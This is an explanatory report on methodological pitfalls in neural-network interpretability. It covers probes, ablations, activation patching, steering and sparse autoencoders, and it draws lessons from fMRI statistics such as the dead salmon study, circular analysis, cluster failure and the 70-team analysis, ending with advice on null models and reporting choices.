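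| Signal | Noise | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

No threshold on channel 1 separates the trials with the signal from those without it. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 removes the noise and recovers the signal exactly, so the best decoder has weights of 1 and −1. The two weights are the same size, although channel 2's average is 2.5 whether or not the signal is present.

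An uninformative channel can even have a larger weight than an informative one. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the two conditions differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated so that the best weights are 1 for channel 1 and 2 for channel 2. A surgeon who used these weights to decide which tissue to spare could spare the tissue at channel 2 and cut the informative tissue at channel 1.

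Their remedy converts the weights w into an activation pattern a, which shows how strongly each channel reflects the decoder's output:

a = Σₓw / Var(wᵀx)

Here Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the channels and wᵀx is the decoder's output. For the four trials above, channel 1 has a variance of 6.5, channel 2 has a variance of 6.25, and their covariance is 6.25. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives (0.25, 0). Dividing this by the variance of the output, 0.25, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly assigns the signal to channel 1 alone. The pattern is only as good as the decoder, because it describes whatever the decoder extracted.

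Probes trained on language models have the same problem. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had two models solve problems by writing out their reasoning. They copied the activation at each written token into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. They then trained 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, to predict from the copied activation whether the answer would be correct.

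The median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the average activations of the two classes, with a cosine of 0.99. The weights changed more than the pattern did when the researchers trained a probe on different questions. An analyst who reads a concept's location or meaning from a probe's weights may therefore be describing the noise that the probe cancels.

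### Controls for probes

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model represents parts of speech. "Table" is nearly always a noun, so a flexible probe that can recognise words could simply memorise a tag for each one. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave every word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict these tags. The model has no reason to represent random tags, so they attributed any success to the probe. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

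selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, its selectivity is only 5 points, and we learn little about the model from the 97%. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for part-of-speech tagging were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind the control. Its method, which queries the model through prompts, scored 74% on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. This made the method look unselective, although the study's other tests suggested that it was selective. The control score was probably high because models represent which word they are reading, which is enough to look up a random tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring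 how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule has a longer code, even if it eventually becomes just as accurate.

In recent studies, researchers design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect. Mehrafarin and Konstas knew that activations from early in the written reasoning were more likely to produce the right answer, so a probe could score well just by detecting a token's position. They shuffled the labels among tokens at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between activations and labels. On Llama, the real probes averaged 0.84 (0.5 is chance) and the control probes averaged 0.55, so position explains little of the result.

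*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicts between instructions, argues that a high probe score should be expected, because if a model sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other, its activity must differ between the two cases at some stage. The study therefore compares its probes with a classifier that sees only a list of the input's properties. The margin over this baseline is more informative than the probe's score alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 95%, 20 points above the baseline.

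None of these controls tests whether the model uses what the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander and colleagues trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the models encoded linguistic properties that were useless for the task. Much of this information came from the word embeddings the models started with. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues removed a property by training a linear probe, deleting the direction it used, and repeating this on what remained until no linear probe worked. They then measured how much the model's predictions had worsened. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing it affected the predictions.

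The repetition is important. In the toy table at the start of this report, deleting unit 1 would ruin a probe that reads colour from it, but a new probe could still recover colour from the other two units. An analyst who checked only the old probe would think the information was gone and, if the model still behaved normally, would wrongly conclude that it doesn't need colour. The remedy is to fit a new probe after the deletion, as the title of *Refit the Probe* (2026) suggests. According to its subtitle, ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity.

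### Reading a concept and changing it

Many researchers add a probe's direction to a model's activations to steer it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for changing it. They constructed a series of directions with the formula

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects for noise, as the weights of 1 and −1 did in the two-channel example. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. A stronger push in any direction changes the model more, so the researchers compared directions at strengths that had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated sentences.

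In three current models, the best direction for detecting true statements scored between 0.96 and 0.98, but steering with it shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with Δμ did. Detection was best with a moderate correction for noise, while steering worked better closer to Δμ. The same pattern held for sentiment, although the best sentiment probe steered about as well as Δμ. Across ten layers, three models and both concepts, the pattern held in 59 of 60 cases.

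This result bears on the decoder's dictum. Among pushes of a given length, a linear readout responds most strongly to one along its own weights. If the later layers read truthfulness as the best probe does, that probe's direction should steer well. It steers weakly, which suggests that the probe is a poor model of how the later layers read truthfulness. Ritchie and colleagues made a similar argument about classifiers and brains. The inference isn't conclusive, because Sadeghi and Becker matched the pushes by their side effects and not by their length.

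Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. They asked Gemma 2-2B about real entities and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly. But when they steered with the difference between the average activations for the two groups, the model refused less often and made up more answers. Amplifying an SAE atom for unfamiliar names up to 50 times produced no more refusals, and ablating the 500 neurons that best distinguished the entities changed nothing.

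Sadeghi and Becker had more success steering towards "unknown" on trivia questions. When a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, steering raised the abstention rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. The results may differ because the two studies labelled questions differently. Galeone and colleagues grouped questions by whether the entity exists, so their direction could reflect anything that distinguishes questions about invented places. Sadeghi and Becker grouped them by the model's own answers, and the model already abstained on most questions in their "unknown" group, so their direction points towards abstaining.

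Galeone and colleagues also found a cosine of about 0.12 to 0.20 between a detecting direction and a refusing direction in four models. They treat this small alignment as a stable property of the models. But they built each direction by adding the output vectors of some words and subtracting those of others, and the two word lists overlap. Both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts it. If the words' vectors were otherwise unrelated and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The steering failures are better evidence of a gap between detection and control than the cosine is.

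Their example of a direction that does both jobs is also less impressive than it sounds. The direction controls whether the model wraps its output in a code block, and it is the difference between the output vectors of the two possible first tokens. Adding it in the last six layers directly makes one token more likely than the other, so it would work regardless of how the model had made the choice.

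### Lesions, silencing and compensation

An ablation tests whether a system uses decoded information more directly than a probe does, but the rest of the system changes in response. In the zebra finches mentioned earlier, Otchy and colleagues (2015) silenced Nif, a region that sends input to the song-control region HVC. Silencing Nif impaired the song by abruptly disturbing HVC. After permanent lesions, the song recovered within days as HVC's activity returned to normal. In rats, briefly inactivating the motor cortex likewise disrupted a learned movement that animals with permanent lesions could still perform.

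Experimenters can make the same mistake in a network by setting a unit to zero. Suppose a later neuron becomes active when its total input exceeds 6. One unit always sends it 5, and another sends it 2 when the text is about France. Zeroing the first unit silences the later neuron on texts about France, so the first unit wrongly looks like part of the model's knowledge of France. Replacing the first unit's activation with its average reveals the error, because the later neuron still works normally.

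Compensation, which researchers also call the hydra effect in language models, produces the opposite error, in which an important part looks unimportant. Here is a simple case with two attention heads that both promote the right answer:

| Heads ablated | Contribution of head A | Contribution of head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

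Ablating either head alone causes a loss of 1, but ablating both causes a loss of 4, twice the sum an analyst would expect from the separate tests. The single ablations also don't show that head A normally supplies three quarters of the total.

The bird needed days to recover, but a model with fixed weights compensates within the same pass through its layers. Measuring quickly therefore can't avoid the compensation, though recording head B's output during the ablation would reveal it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* classifies such cases as overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions. The obvious one is to ablate parts together, but a model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs of heads, so the analyst needs a hypothesis about which parts back each other up.

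### What lesions found in a microprocessor

In 2017, Jonas and Kording tested lesions on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the chip used in an early Atari games console and ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it. They then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started.

Nearly half of the transistors could be disabled individually without stopping any game. A similar number were each necessary for all three games, and the rest for only one or two. No transistor is specialised for a game, though a neuroscientist with comparable results might report having found the Donkey Kong transistors. Each transistor helps to carry out a basic operation, such as adding two numbers, and the games differ in which operations they need at startup.

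Jonas and Kording's lesions were accurate, repeatable and complete, so better equipment would not have prevented the mistake of naming a part after the behaviour that fails without it. Vilas and colleagues raised a similar problem with accounts of factual recall that gave only a location. A researcher might ablate neurons in a language model, test it on arithmetic, translation and law, and find a few neurons that matter only for law. This is the same kind of evidence that Jonas and Kording had for Donkey Kong transistors. Testing more tasks would help, since a neuron needed for law might also be needed for any text with numbered clauses.

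### Patching through a dormant path

Patching replaces activity with real activity from another input, which seems to avoid some of these problems. But patching only one direction can produce a combination that never occurs naturally, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023.

Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is 1 for questions about France and −1 for questions about Italy, but later layers don't use it. Unit 2 is 0 for both, but if it were positive, later layers would promote "Paris". The model normally gets its answer without using either unit. An experimenter runs the model on the Italian question and replaces the activation's component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) with its value from the French question. This component is 0.71 for the French activation, (1, 0), and −0.71 for the Italian one, (−1, 0), so the patch moves the Italian activation by 1.41 along the diagonal,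 which adds 1 to each unit.

| Patch | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 | None |
| Unit 1 only | 1 | 0 | None |
| Unit 2 only | −1 | 0 | None |
| Diagonal | 0 | 1 | Towards "Paris" |

The diagonal correlates with the country only because of unit 1, and patching it changes the answer only because of unit 2, through a path that is dormant on real inputs. The diagonal still seems to carry the country, because the answer changes as predicted. A program that searches for the direction with the strongest effect could easily find the diagonal.

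In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion, so filtering by that definition would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. This is a good argument against applying the definition mechanically, but the example above is still a problem. An analyst can check for such cases by patching the parts separately and comparing the patched values with those on ordinary inputs. In that example, unit 2 would stand out because no real question sets it to 1.

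### Activity outside its normal range

Any intervention, including replacing an activation with its average, can push activity to values that later layers have never received. For example, the average of the activations for the seven weekdays lies inside the circle they form, where a model's answers became erratic.

A strong enough push in any direction can change a model's behaviour, so Sadeghi and Becker also steered along random directions with the same side effect. On the questions where their "unknown" direction raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 points, random directions raised them by 7, 9 and 1, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" direction. The comparison gave no clear evidence that steering helps a model retrieve forgotten facts. On questions that a model first answered wrongly but then answered correctly in at least one of five further attempts, steering corrected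 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tried to stay closer to normal activity by rotating an activation without changing its length. For each question, they built a separate direction that pointed towards activations from written reasoning that had produced the correct answer and away from activations from reasoning that had not. Rotating once, before Llama began to answer, raised its average accuracy from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it wrote out its reasoning. But accuracy fell to 6% when they rotated the activation fully at every token, towards the average of the successful activations, so an intervention can reduce accuracy even when it preserves the activation's length.

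The 85% accuracy depended partly on the answer key, because the researchers selected the direction for each question by checking which activations led to its correct answer. When they averaged the directions over a task, accuracy fell back to 46%. The experiment shows that one well-chosen change is enough to produce the answer, but not that the model had worked out the answer before the change.

### What each test allows an analyst to claim

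The evidence required depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues contrast the surgeon, who needs to know where a signal comes from, with an engineer who builds a device that lets a paralysed person communicate and only needs an accurate decoder. Similarly, a probe that monitors a language model can be useful even if the model never uses the decoded information. Anyone who wants to explain or remove a behaviour, however, needs evidence that the model uses that information.

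| Result | What the analyst can claim | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe beats its controls | A weighted sum of the activity can recover the variable | The model may not use it |
| A unit has a large probe weight | The probe relies on the unit | The unit may only cancel noise |
| The probe's output predicts behaviour | The information is in a form that could guide the behaviour | Both may depend on something else |
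| Ablation changes the behaviour | The behaviour depends on this part under these conditions | The damage may be indirect, and the part's operation is unknown |
| Ablation changes nothing | The system can manage without this part | Another part may have taken over |
| Patching a direction changes the answer | Activity along this direction can control the answer | The effect may run through a path that is normally dormant |
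| Steering works better than random directions | The direction has a specific effect at this strength | The model may never produce such activity itself |

To claim that part of a model performs a particular operation, an analyst has to predict more than a change in the final answer. Hu and colleagues suggest specifying where and when an intervention's effects should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. For example, if a head supposedly looks up a city's country, replacing "Paris" with "Rome" in the head's input should change the country represented in later layers and the answer to a question about the currency before 2002, but not the answer to a question about the number of letters in the city's name.

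## Running null models and reporting analytic choices

An analyst can run any of these tests in many ways, and some of those ways produce false positives. Brain-imaging researchers learned how easily this happens by applying their usual analyses to scans of a dead fish and of people doing no task, and by giving 70 teams the same data to analyse. Interpretability researchers have since tried similar checks, mostly by analysing networks with random weights.

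### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 differed at p < 0.001, and several of these formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

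A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is no real effect. With 8,064 tests and a threshold of 0.001, chance alone should produce about eight false positives. The salmon had twice as many. This isn't very surprising, because the researchers had smoothed the data, and false positives in smoothed data come in groups.

Bennett and colleagues then applied two standard corrections. The first limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of getting even one false positive among all the tests. The simplest such method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, but they used a less strict one that allows for smoothness. The second limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the positive results. No voxels remained significant under either correction, even when the researchers raised the permitted rate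 from 5% to 25%.

*The Failure of Blobology*, an opinion piece, attributes the signal to susceptibility artefacts, which are distortions of the scanner's magnetic field. If that is right, correcting for many tests may not remove the signal. The correction removes most chance findings, but a systematic artefact becomes more significant as researchers collect more data.

Most published studies already used a correction. When Bennett and colleagues turned the poster into a journal paper, they counted 193 of 260 fMRI studies (74%) in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* that used one. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 studies did. Many of the other researchers relied on a strict threshold and a minimum cluster size, but they didn't adjust these cutoffs for the number of voxels, using the same ones for 15,000 as for 45,000. Studies without formal correction continued to appear. *An Updated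 Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a review of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012, of which 41% reported no formal correction.

### Selecting and testing on the same data

Correcting for multiple tests doesn't fix circular analysis, or double dipping, in which researchers pick voxels because they show an effect and then measure the size of the effect in the same data. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, an analyst finds no overall change in neurons' firing after a manipulation, so he splits the neurons by their activity beforehand and finds that the quiet ones became more active. Noise alone would produce this, because some neurons were quiet at first only by chance and later returned to their usual rate.

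In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) noticed that many studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality, which is higher than the reliability of the measures should allow. If repeated brain measurements correlate with each other at 0.7 and repeated questionnaires at 0.8, the highest correlation we should expect between the two measures is √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind more than 50 articles how they had computed their correlations. More than half had computed a correlation for every voxel and then averaged only the voxels that passed a threshold.

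Suppose a study has 16 participants and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. A correlation has to exceed 0.74 to reach p < 0.001, and about ten voxels will do so by chance. Selecting these voxels guarantees that their average correlation also exceeds 0.74. Vul and Pashler (2012) describe an earlier case in which an analysis found a variety of stable preferences in brain voxels, then found a similar variety in voxels from the nasal cavity.

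Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but attributed this to small samples combined with strict thresholds. In the example, a true correlation of 0.4 can reach significance only if chance nearly doubles it. With 100 participants, the cutoff falls to 0.32, so the same correlation can reach significance without being inflated. By this explanation, correcting for many tests makes the inflation worse because it raises the cutoff. Selecting voxels in one half of the data and measuring them in the other half gives an unbiased estimate under either explanation, but only a larger sample makes researchers likely to detect the effect.

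Circular analysis was common in leading journals too. Begley, in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, reports that Kriegeskorte, Baker and colleagues checked 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 and found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, though some of the effects would have survived a proper test. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, uses the term more broadly, for studies that present a consequence of known facts as a discovery, and estimates that more than 3,000 such studies appeared in a decade. Rubinov proposes building the known facts into a benchmark model and testing new claims against it, which is also the idea behind the artificial data used to test rotations in the motor cortex.

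### False clusters

Many researchers who did correct for multiple tests applied the correction to clusters of voxels. They first kept all voxels with p-values below a lenient threshold, such as 0.01, and then tested whether any group of neighbouring voxels was larger than chance would produce. This test depends on a theory of how large clusters get by chance.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested that theory in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took brain scans of healthy people at rest, analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, and ran 3 million group analyses with the three main software packages. Any significant result was a false positive, so about 5% of the analyses should have had one. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% for tests of single voxels but went well above it for tests of clusters. Reimers quotes their highest rate as 70% in *Are FMRI Data Analysis Methods Reliable?*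 (2016).

The theory assumes that the correlation between voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve and that the data are equally smooth everywhere in the brain. In real scans, distant voxels are more strongly correlated than this and smoothness varies, so chance clusters are larger than the theory predicts. A stricter first threshold of p = 0.001 reduces the problem. A permutation test, which shuffles the data many times and records how large the clusters get, is another solution.

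*Cluster failure* originally said that its results called some 40,000 studies into question, and newspapers repeated the figure. NISOX's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) recounts that the researchers asked the journal to change this to "a number of fMRI studies". The journal initially declined because the change corrected an interpretation rather than a fact, but later agreed. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst setting.

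Critics also objected that each analysis used only one pretend task, with the same timing for everyone, so the "false" positives might have reflected something the participants really had in common. Eklund and colleagues repeated the analyses with two pretend tasks and then with different timings for each person, and the error rates did not fall. Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) pointed out in a commentary that the results also depend heavily on the voxel size to which researchers resample their scans.

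The permutation test also failed in some cases. To test whether a single group shows an effect, it randomly flips the sign of each person's result, which assumes that noise is as likely to be positive as negative. In scans from Oulu in Finland, many people had an artefact near the same large vein, and the test often reported it as an effect. The error rate fell to 5% only after the researchers retrained an artefact-removal program and tested for both increases and decreases. Resting scans were therefore a good null model for a response to the task, but they still contained signals that were consistent across people.

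### Seventy teams, one data set

Researchers who all correct for multiple tests, avoid circularity and use valid statistics can still disagree. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues measured how much. They gave 70 teams the brain scans of 108 people making decisions about risky gambles, and nine hypotheses to test, such as that activity in a certain region rose with the size of a possible gain. Each team analysed the data as it normally would and answered yes or no to each hypothesis.

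No two teams used the same sequence of steps. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams said yes, and for three others only about 6% did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% said yes. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. Researchers who bet on the outcome in prediction markets expected far more positive results. The market for people outside the teams predicted that 69% of the answers would be yes on average, but fewer than a third were.

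The teams' brain maps agreed more than their yes-or-no answers did. Before thresholding, most maps for a given hypothesis were clearly correlated, and pooling them showed significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. A yes-or-no answer turns a small difference in evidence into a disagreement, but thresholds didn't explain all the variation. The answers still varied about as much when the organisers applied the same threshold and region boundaries to every map.

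Some of the variation came from mistakes. Seven teams produced maps that correlated negatively with the majority's for two hypotheses, and four of these teams had failed to separate the effect of a larger gain from the general effect of doing the task. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, argue that avoidable pitfalls contribute to disagreement in such studies. Mistakes are also a problem for pooling results. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which combines maps from 55 of the teams, notes that the approach assumes every analysis is correct.

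Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend sharing unthresholded maps, sharing code, and running several analyses of the same data, called a multiverse analysis. They also support preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan beforehand. This stops a team from trying many analyses and reporting the best, but two teams could still register different plans and reach different answers. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides the results of 24 common analyses for each of 1,080 people to help researchers find out which choices matter.

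### A language model with random weights

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, since revised), Méloux and colleagues repeat the salmon experiment on BERT with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether each layer's principal components correlated with whether the review was positive. Without a correction, several components did at p < 0.05.

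Suppose an analyst uses 300 sentences to test 50 components in each of 12 layers. At a threshold of p < 0.05, those 600 tests would produce about 30 false positives if there were no real effects. A correlation of 0.12 is enough to pass that threshold. The Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/600, or about 0.00008, which requires a correlation of about 0.23. Méloux and colleagues did not expect their weak correlations to survive such a correction.

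They also trained a probe on the random network, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. Unlike the salmon, which received no information about the photographs, a random network still processes its input. Each word has its own random vector, so a sentence's average activation reflects which words it contains, and words like "terrible" predict a bad review. The probe's success can therefore be real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned about sentiment.

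Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretation can fail:

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, or the analyst ignores how many tests were run | Corrections, repeated runs and error bars |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly, as when a few straight directions have to describe a curve | Reporting how badly it fits |
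| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Reporting all of them, or running more informative interventions |
| Mismatch between the measurement and the claim | A probe can read a concept, and the analyst says the network computes it | Comparison with a suitable null model |

They consider non-identifiability the deepest problem. The random BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch.

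Comparing a trained network with random ones can change the conclusion considerably. Méloux and colleagues trained sentiment probes on every layer of BERT and of 100 random versions of it, using 1,000 sentences. The probes on every layer of the real model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than those on the random versions. When the probes classified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better. Above-chance accuracy is therefore poor evidence that training put the information there, although a larger sample or a harder task might still reveal a difference for sentiment.

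### Dictionaries for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of each model. A language model described each atom, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text activate the atom.

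| Version of the model | Vectors for the input tokens | Layers | Description scores in the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High |
| Random layers | Trained | Random | Similar to trained |
| Everything random | Random, but fixed for each token | Random | Similar to trained |
| Control | New random numbers each time a token appears | Trained | Near chance |

The two random versions test different claims. A network with random layers but trained token vectors (embeddings) still contains whatever the embeddings learned about words, so it is a null model for the claim that the layers learned something, but not for the claim that the dictionary found something meaningful. Randomising the embeddings as well removes everything the model learned, but "Paris" still has the same vector each time it appears. Only the control breaks this link between token and vector,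 and only its scores fell to chance. High scores may therefore need little more than atoms that respond to particular tokens, since a description such as "responds to the word Paris" would be accurate for such an atom even in a random network.

Part of the explanation may be that random layers preserve sparse structure. If an input is 3 times one atom plus 2 times another, multiplying it by any matrix gives 3 times the first transformed atom plus 2 times the second. A sparse autoencoder can still find the transformed atoms. Heap and colleagues also found that small random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser, and they left open which effect matters more.

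Heap and colleagues could separate trained from random models with a different measure, how widely each atom's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models this spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the atoms there represent more abstract properties. In random models most atoms stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random networks. In one, the description scores of a one-layer language model dropped when its weights were random. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models. In the other earlier study, dictionaries for a model trained on chess games captured much more meaningful structure than those for a random model. Heap and colleagues reply that language is unusual because meaningful things, such as rare words, are already sparse in the input, while useful chess concepts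 are not necessarily sparse.

Korznikov and colleagues cite the study under an earlier title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title makes the narrower claim that the scores don't distinguish trained transformers from random ones. The study doesn't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Stability across seeds may be a better test, since Gerasimov and colleagues found far fewer stable atoms when the underlying network was random.

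### How patching depends on the analyst's choices

Interventions involve at least as many choices as probes do. An analyst who patches a head's normal activation into a run on a corrupted prompt must choose how to corrupt the prompt and how to measure whether the right answer recovers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Zhang and Nanda showing that the results are sensitive to the experimental design, and other work in which minor choices changed the resulting circuits.

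Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the analyst corrupts it by adding noise to every word. Head A normally raises the scores of all capital cities, and head B raises only the score of Paris. The model turns its scores for possible next words into probabilities with softmax.

| Head patched | Score for "Paris" | Score for "Rome" | Score for "the" | Probability of "Paris" | "Paris" score minus "Rome" score |
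|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 11% | 0 |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33% | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 24% | 1 |

Head A matters more when measured by the probability of "Paris", but it has no effect on the difference between "Paris" and "Rome". Both measurements are correct. The probability shows what makes the model output "Paris", while the difference shows what tips the output toward favoring "Paris" over "Rome".

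The choice of corruption also affects the result. If the analyst replaces "France" with "Italy" instead of adding noise, both prompts ask for a capital, so head A has the same activation in both and patching it has no effect by either measure. An analyst who reports only that "head B retrieves the capital" omits the choices of measure and corruption that determined this result.

Similarly, more than one circuit can pass the same test. In an example from Méloux and colleagues, two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a proposed circuit, an analyst sets every unit outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still correct. The circuit containing only A passes, and so does the one containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because they are the same size.

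If the analyst instead sets the excluded unit to 1, the output is always 1 and neither small circuit passes. This change in replacement value reduces the acceptable circuits from three to one, the circuit containing both units. Méloux and colleagues reach the same answer by also testing whether each circuit predicts the effects of interventions. When the input is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the real output is 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. They note that this works here because we already know which units to change. In a large model, finding the right interventions is an unsolved problem.

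### Choosing a null model

A random network is only one of several possible null models, and most of the others are cheaper:

| Null model | What stays the same | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | All activations | Is the link to the labels stronger than this analysis would find by chance? |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture, and which token is which | Did the result require any training? |
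| Random layers with trained embeddings | The above, plus what the embeddings learned | Did the layers add anything? |
| One block with new random weights | The rest of the trained model | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Distances, and everything a linear probe can read | Are the neurons special, or would any directions do? |
| A partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the early stages of learning | Did the structure appear together with the ability it is supposed to explain? |

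An unsuitable null model can make almost any result look impressive. For example, a sentiment probe on a BERT with random weights might easily beat one trained on shuffled labels, because the words themselves predict the labels.

Méloux and colleagues trained probes to predict the location of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last layer when the embeddings were passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layer. The trained layers therefore contribute something, but an analyst who compared the probe only with guessing would also have credited them with information the embeddings already contained.

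To get a p-value, the analyst runs the whole analysis on B null models and counts how many do at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + number that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real model among the possibilities. If it were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. It is 0.05 with 19 null models, 0.048 with 20 and about 0.01 with 100. A result that beats every null model by a wide margin gets the same p-value as one that barely beats them all, so researchers should also report the size of the difference.

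This limit is awkward when there are many tests. A Bonferroni correction for the 600 correlations above would require 11,999 random networks. The solution, which Gröger and colleagues used when comparing layers, is to record only the strongest of the 600 correlations in each random network. If the strongest correlation in the real model is stronger than all of those from 99 random networks, the p-value is 0.01, already corrected for the number of tests. This method also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring layers, which Bonferroni ignores.

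### Reporting the choices

Analysts of language models can easily repeat the circular analyses of the fMRI studies, because a dictionary gives them many atoms to choose from. Suppose 100 texts are labeled by coin toss, and each of 16,384 atoms is active on a random half of the texts. The best atom will match about 70 of the labels, but it will match only about 50 on 100 new texts labeled the same way. Anyone who searches for the best atom, head or layer should therefore measure its effect on texts not used in the search.

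Trying several designs raises the chance of a false positive, just as trying several atoms does. Three kinds of corruption, two measures and three replacement values make 18 versions of a patching experiment. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at p < 0.05 would be 60%. The real chance is lower because the versions overlap, but readers can't judge it unless the analyst reports how many versions were tried. It is better to run all 18 and show which heads matter in every one. A head that matters only under some corruptions may still be interesting, as head A was, but any claim about it should name those corruptions.

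A table with the effect of every head or atom, including those left out of the circuit, is the equivalent of a brain map without a threshold. Publishing it lets others apply their own cutoff and combine studies. Méloux and colleagues do not apply these requirements to exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses. That is reasonable as long as the hypotheses are later tested on new data.

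A version of the 70-team study would be fairly easy to run on a language model. The organisers could give each team the same open model and ask which components perform a certain task, without paying for brain scans. They would first have to decide what counts as agreement. Trott suggests five ways in which components of different models can correspond: what they do, when they appear in training, where they are, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. The organisers could use most of these to compare the teams' answers too. If two teams named different heads but agreed on the function, the organisers could ablate both sets together to see whether each is a backup for the other.
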